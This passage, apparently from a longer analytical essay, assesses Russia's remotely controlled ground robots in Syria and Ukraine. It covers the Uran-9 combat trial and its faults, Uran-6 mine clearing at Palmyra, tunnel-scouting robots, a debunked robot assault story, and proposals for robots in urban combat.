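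The short range also put the operators at risk, although such a robot is mainly meant to keep soldiers out of fire. The National Interest points out that the control vehicle is likely to be exposed at such distances. StrategyPage reports that this vehicle, a truck, had to stay within 400 metres of the robot. At that distance, many of the weapons that threaten the robot can also reach the truck.

Allik and colleagues explain that buildings interfere with radio signals and can cut them off. An operator could control the robot by cable instead, but the cable may snag. A drone overhead could relay the signal, and they understood that Russia was working on this, but it only works where drones can fly freely. The remaining option is a robot that needs fewer instructions, though they thought it unlikely that Russia could soon field a fully autonomous one.

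### How Anisimov thought such robots should fight

Anisimov treated most of these faults as problems of combat ground robots in general. According to Bendett's summary, Anisimov listed low autonomy, little automation in control and maintenance, short communication range, and trouble telling friend from foe. He also warned that an operator watching a battle remotely through many cameras and sensors may not understand events quickly enough to respond.

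He forecast that ground robots would need another 10 to 15 years, which would mean 2028 to 2033. English accounts differ on what he thought they could not do until then. Bendett writes that they would be unable to take part in combat effectively. Defence Blog's article on BAE Systems quotes him more narrowly, as saying they could not perform their tasks "in the classical types of combat operations".

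The narrower version fits his advice better, because he saw some uses for the robots. He proposed sending them against fixed, well-defended positions, preferably for a single use and from a stationary position, with repair crews nearby. He thought they should always work with other troops, since a breakdown would otherwise endanger the mission. For the longer term, he wanted secure communications, better optics and navigation that worked without satellites.

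Anisimov's report deserves more weight than the ministry's praise because he worked for the ministry, had detailed counts of faults, and contradicted what his employer would soon tell the press. Bendett still added "if true" when he called the review candid. A later study of ground robots by the British company BAE Systems reached similar conclusions, but it is weak independent confirmation, although Kohanets presents it as an outside assessment. The points that Defence Blog reports from the study, including the 2 km sensor limit and the delays in firing, match Anisimov's findings so closely that BAE probably took them from him.

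### Industry's answer

In September 2018 an unnamed industry source told Jane's that the Uran-9 had "demonstrated high performance in an operational environment" in Syria. The source added that industry was working to improve the robot's range, response time and data bandwidth. All three had been problems, so the planned improvements fit Anisimov's account better than the claim of high performance.

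The upgrade also raised the number of Shmel rockets from six to twelve. More rockets would help in an assault on a building but would not help the operators keep control of the vehicle. The reports of the upgrade mention neither a stabiliser nor new running gear. According to the copy of the Jane's report in Asymmetric Dialogue's *Russia upgrades Uran-9 combat UGV* (2018), the source expected trials to end that year.

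In January 2019 Vladimir Dmitriev, the head of Kalashnikov, announced that the Russian army had adopted the Uran-9 and that the first production batch was nearly complete. Citing the Russian state outlet RT, Nguyen (2019) reports in *Russia officially equips Uran-9 combat robot* that the manufacturer had overcome the limitations found in testing. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, accepted that the faults might have been fixed but rejected the claim of high performance in Syria. None of these reports gives a new control range or a count of faults from a later trial to compare with Anisimov's figures.

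Bendett viewed the trial less favorably than the ministry, which praised it, but less harshly than the Western press, which later mocked it. He thought it logical to test the Uran-9 in combat as part of a long development, since Russia was trying out so many other weapons in Syria, and serious glitches would not be surprising in a first combat trial. But the ministry had been testing the robot at home for some time, and so many failures at once suggested to him that Russia had wider problems with armed ground robots. He called the trial a useful lesson for other designers and said the Uran-9 was still a test bed.

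Some evidence suggests that the military learned from the trial. Bendett and colleagues write that by 2021 the failures had guided the ministry's thinking about future combat robots. Russian specialists were discussing whether to use vehicles like the Uran-9 in single engagements, alongside crewed units, to locate enemy positions and draw fire. Anisimov had proposed something similar.

Some Russian commentators wanted to give up purpose-built robots of this size and instead convert existing armoured vehicles, such as the BMP-3 infantry carrier, which are bigger, better protected and can drive to battle with the rest of the unit. Others wanted to restrict the Uran-9 to reconnaissance and small wars, because heavy artillery would destroy it in a battle between armoured forces.

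### Exercises and Ukraine

The Uran-9 took part in the large Vostok exercise in 2018. Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu visited the factory in April 2021 and heard that the armed forces would soon receive 20 vehicles. MilitaryLeak also mentions a batch of five ready for delivery, which would match the 20 if each of the five was a complete set of four robots. The ministry planned to form a unit with 20 of the robots and study their use in combat over the next few years.

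That September, operators fired missiles and flamethrower rockets from combat robots by remote control during the Zapad exercise, according to a report that the weapons database Deagel lists under the Uran-9. Such a demonstration does not show how well the remote-control link would work in a town.

Kalashnikov announced the Uran-9's adoption in January 2019, but on 1 October 2021 the head of the Ground Forces, General Oleg Salyukov, told the ministry's newspaper that the army would accept it into service during 2022. Cranny-Evans (2021), reporting this for Jane's, adds that large-scale tests that year would help decide how many to buy. The army may have approved the design in 2019 and not yet decided whether to use it in ordinary units. In any case, the 2019 announcement is poor evidence that soldiers had a working weapon.

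Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, before those tests could have finished. In October 2025 Kohanets, citing Defence Blog, reported that the Uran-9 had seen no verified combat use in that war. Russian units had turned to improvised ground robots built in workshops. There had also been no public export contract, although Myanmar's military leaders had watched demonstrations in Russia over several years.

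UNITED24 Media is a partisan source on Russian weapons, and a lack of sightings doesn't prove that a robot wasn't used. Bendett had good reasons to doubt that the Uran-9 had been in Syria, but it had been there. However, the Syrian trial was brief and Russia kept it quiet, whereas both sides have filmed the war in Ukraine heavily for years. If Russia had used the Uran-9 in Ukraine in any numbers, someone would very probably have recorded it.

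## Mine-clearing and scouting robots, and a reported robot assault

The ground robot that Russia showed off most readily in Syria was the Uran-6, an unarmed, remotely controlled mine-clearing machine. It runs on tracks and weighs up to six tonnes. On 30 March 2016, three weeks after VPK printed Gerasimov's speech, the Defence Ministry announced that Russian engineers would take it to Palmyra, which Syrian government forces had just recaptured from the Islamic State. According to TASS's *Russia to use Uran-6 systems to clear mines in Syria's Palmyra* (2016), teams of sappers and mine-sniffing dogs went too.

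### Clearing Palmyra

The Uran-6's operator watches from a distance through cameras that give an all-round view, so a mine that goes off damages the machine rather than a person. Allik and colleagues list five interchangeable attachments, including a roller, a mill and a tiller. The roller presses on the ground hard enough to set off buried mines, while the mill and tiller dig into the soil and either break the mines up or explode them.

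This works best against mines that react to weight. Palmyra also had many improvised bombs, some of which fighters could set off by radio from a safe distance. Allik and colleagues point out that images from Syria show Russian troops often used jammers alongside their mine-clearing robots to block such signals.

On 31 March Lieutenant General Sergei Rudskoi of the General Staff estimated that more than 180 hectares needed clearing and said that robots would take the most difficult sections. Interfax's *More than 180 hectares need to be cleared of mines in Palmyra* (2016) calls them "Uran-2s", apparently a slip. The ministry then issued running totals:

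| Date in 2016 | Area cleared | Explosive devices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April (previous 24 hours) | 20 hectares | 152 |
| 12 April (since 1 April) | 182 hectares | 2,987 |
| 20 May (final) | 825 hectares | About 19,000 |

Only the first of these separates the robots' work from everyone else's. Sputnik (2016) reported that robots cleared three of the 20 hectares that day, or 15 per cent. That share shouldn't be applied to the whole operation, because the day was not typical. The engineers found fewer than eight devices per hectare, against an average of 23 in the final figures that Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu gave in *Mission Accomplished* (2016). The totals also measure how much work the teams did, whereas judging the robot would require knowing how many live mines it left behind.

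On 1 April a Syrian engineer officer, Lieutenant Qassen Shpib, told TASS and other reporters that clearing houses was now the major difficulty. A six-tonne tracked vehicle can work in a street or a field but is little use on stairs, so people and dogs must have done most of the work indoors. By February 2018, according to Russian figures that Thomas cites, the engineers had cleared more than 17,000 buildings in Syria as well as 6,500 hectares of land.

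Praise for the Uran-6 came largely from people with an interest in its success. In May 2016 Valery Varlamov of Rosoboronexport, the state arms exporter, said the machine had proved effective at Palmyra. Sputnik's *Rosoboronexport Plans to Export Anti-Mine Robot Uran-6* (2016) reports that the company had already drawn up a specification for an export version. Lieutenant General Yuri Stavitsky, who commanded the engineer troops, later said that Russia's new mine-clearing vehicles and protective suits had done well in Syria. TASS's *Russia's new mine-clearing hardware gets high praise in Syria* reports that he cited sappers' survival in accidents, which is stronger evidence for the suits than for the robots.

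Shephard Media's *Russia takes the first production-standard Uran-6 UGVs* describes the machine in Syria as a prototype and says the production model included design changes made after the deployment. These changes are the one sign that the trial exposed weaknesses. Unlike Anisimov's report on the Uran-9, the article gives no count of faults.

The ministry's statements from spring 2016 show that the Syrian tests started earlier than late 2016, the date Allik and colleagues give. Army Technology also dates the start to April.

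### Looking into tunnels

Fighters in Syrian cities dug tunnels three to four metres down, often below the foundations of buildings. To inspect them, Russia tried the Scarab (*Skarabey*), a wheeled platform only 15 cm high with a high-resolution video camera, a microphone and a heat sensor. Its electric motor made almost no noise. An operator could stay outside and use it to watch and listen in a tunnel that a sapper would previously have crawled into.

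Russian troops also tested the Sfera, a ball that a soldier can throw into a tunnel or drop from five metres. It rights itself and transmits pictures from four cameras that together give a 360-degree view. Soldiers called it the "roly-poly".

Thomas takes these descriptions from Russian newspapers and military media of 2018. They show what the Scarab was for but give no control range, so it is unclear how far it could go underground before earth and concrete cut off the signal. They also don't include figures for tunnels searched or losses.

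### The assault in Latakia

Armed robots are also reported to have led Syrian infantry into battle. In the fullest version of the story, six Platform-M and four Argo robots advanced on rebel positions in Latakia province while a drone watched from above. Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, lists the Platform-M's weapons as a machine gun and four anti-tank grenade launchers. The robots came within 100 metres and opened fire. When the rebels shot back, they revealed their positions, which Russian self-propelled guns then destroyed using coordinates from Andromeda-D, an automated command system of Russia's airborne troops. About 70 rebels and no Syrian soldiers reportedly died.

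The reported assault almost certainly did not happen. It would have been the first successful robot assault in a war, and a reconnaissance-fire loop in which robots drew enemy fire to expose targets.

Bellingcat's *Were Russian Combat Robots Used in Syria?* (2016) traced the story to a post by Aleksandr Popov, a prolific writer on the Russian social network Maxpark, on 20 December 2015. His earlier posts gave no sign that he had contacts in either army. A popular LiveJournal account copied the text on 24 December. The next day, the Russian state-funded outlet Sputnik published a tidier version with the same robots, place and death toll.

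A battle did take place that December, when Syrian government forces took the height and a nearby telecommunications tower. But a Syrian television report from the tower, broadcast on 19 December, shows no robots and does not mention Russians. Other reports put the dead at 20 or a little over 25, and some said the Lebanese militia Hezbollah had helped. One picture in Popov's post came from a broadcast about the war between Saudi Arabia and Yemen, and his pictures of robots came from training exercises. Bellingcat said Sputnik might have had inside knowledge but thought it more likely that the site had rewritten a fake story.

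The main evidence against the reported assault is that Popov's pictures were of other events and the coverage from the battlefield matches none of his details about robots. A lack of photographs alone would be weak evidence, since the Uran-9 also went to Syria without anyone publishing a confirmed picture at the time.

The story kept circulating after Bellingcat debunked it on 15 January 2016. Within a week, Defense Mirror's *Russia Sending Assault Robots to Aid Syrian Soldiers?* (2016) repeated a claim by the website DEBKAfile that both types of robot were in the field. The Russian outlets Vzglyad and Svobodnaya Pressa ran versions in February and May 2017, and Thomas drew on both for his 2020 study. He attributes one to the "blogosphere". Elsewhere in the study he describes a "purported" attack in late 2016, again in Latakia with six Platform-Ms and four Argos. The matching numbers suggest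 that this is Popov's battle with the wrong year. Thomas's 2021 study then repeated the blog report among its examples of robots tested in Syria. By then the story had appeared in several newspapers and two research papers, none of which added independent evidence.

### A plan for robots in city fighting

In October 2016 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin told students in Tomsk that the Syrian campaign had shown that "the future belongs to robotics and unmanned aircraft", according to TASS. He added that Russia had too few people to defend its territory without new weapons. Gerasimov also mentioned robots in an undated remark about Syria as the "prototype" of a new generation of war, but in the remark as Bendett quotes it in *Battle Robots Rivalry and the Future of War*, the robots belonged to the United States and its allies.

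The most detailed proposal came from the military writer P. A. Dul'nev in 2017. He published it in the journal of the Academy of Military Sciences, which had printed Gerasimov's speech the year before. Dul'nev started from the problem that storming buildings costs an army more soldiers than anything else in a city. The fighting goes on at close range in streets, on rooftops and underground at once, and breaks up into separate small battles. He wanted robots to take over the most exposed tasks, and grouped them by protection and weight:

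| Robot | Protection or weight | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy | Armour like a tank's | Destroy strongpoints; clear a way through minefields with a bulldozer blade |
| Medium | Armour like an infantry fighting vehicle's | Cover the flanks, hold captured ground, support the heavy robots |
| Light, armed | Up to 1,000 kg, proof against small arms | Destroy unarmoured vehicles, guard command posts |
| Light, scouting | Up to 300 kg, proof against splinters | Watch and listen to the enemy, survey the ground |
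| Transport | Up to 100 kg | Carry explosives and supplies for the assault troops |

In his scheme, light robots and drones would open the attack by finding and destroying mortars and heavy machine guns. Heavy robots would then advance under artillery fire, shoot directly at the defenders and break through the obstacles. Medium and light robots would cover them and protect remote-controlled carriers taking explosives to the target. Finally, the covering group would sweep the captured position.

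Dul'nev was describing machines that Russia still had to develop. The Uran-9 had much lighter armour than he wanted for the robots in front. He also listed problems that would have stopped the plan from working in 2017. Each robot had its own control system, so groups of different models could hardly cooperate. The robots needed shared radio links that an enemy could not jam, a way to tell friend from foe, and protection against hostile software. They also had to work near other transmitters, including Russia's own jammers.

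Neither his ground robots nor his drones could detect underground passages or identify the details of obstacles such as mixed minefields, which combine different types of mine. These limitations mattered particularly in Syria. The Scarab could explore a tunnel, but only after somebody had found the entrance.

Other Russian authors gave robots a smaller role. In November 2018 three of them proposed a new standard assault team for the Ground Forces' field manual, made up of three infantry platoons, a tank platoon, combat engineers and two engineering vehicles. They did not list robots as part of the team, but they recommended robotic devices for reconnaissance and, in some cases, for engaging the enemy. A 2019 article in *Military Thought* assigned one engineering robot to each assault party. The robot would follow the tanks until they met a barricade, then move ahead to push or dig a way through.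 In the same journal that year, two authors forecast that robots would eventually do up to half of all engineering support and cut casualties by 30 to 35 per cent. Thomas reports these figures without citing a trial to support them.

### Why clearing was easier than fighting

If the Uran-6 loses contact with its operator, it can stand still until someone restores the link, because mines don't move. An armed robot that stops in the middle of a fight is a target. Its operator also has to know where the enemy and friendly troops are, while someone clearing a field mostly needs to see the next few metres. Bendett considers the operator's poor grasp of events probably the Uran-9's most crucial failure. Where the army already holds the ground, the operator of a mine-clearing robot can also stand close enough for a short-range radio to work.

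Anisimov's advice to send armed robots against fixed positions, where the situation changes slowly, supports this explanation. It suggests that the pace of the task may matter more than whether the robot carries a gun. American practice also supports this explanation. When Bendett wrote, the US Army was using many small ground robots for non-combat jobs but did not expect an armed combat vehicle until about 2023.

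The Syrian evidence is weaker than it looks. The Uran-6 worked in Palmyra after the battle, while the Uran-9 went on what Anisimov called combat missions, so comparing them can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of an enemy's presence. Nobody has shown that a mine-clearing robot would have kept its link, or survived, under fire. The ministry praised both machines in May 2018, so its praise doesn't show which performed better. Scouting is also a doubtful case, because a tunnel may contain armed men and blocks radio at least as badly as a row of houses. The Scarab's advantage was that losing it did little harm, whereas a disabled 12-tonne vehicle could hold up an attack.

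### Ukraine

Russia has used the Uran-6 in Ukraine much as it did at Palmyra. Popular Science's *Russia's mine-clearing robot has its safety limitations* describes it clearing explosives behind the front lines, apparently only where Russian forces felt safe, and attributes this to the robot's short-range remote control. An army breaching a minefield during an attack needs the robot much further forward.

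The armed side of the Syrian programme has not carried over in the same way. In Syria, the defence industry supplied purpose-built prototypes for the ministry to test, but in 2025 Kohanets reported workshop-built robots in place of the Uran-9. This change does not show whether soldiers still prefer to use robots for slow, dangerous work rather than combat, because a workshop can fit either a cargo tray or a machine gun to the same chassis.
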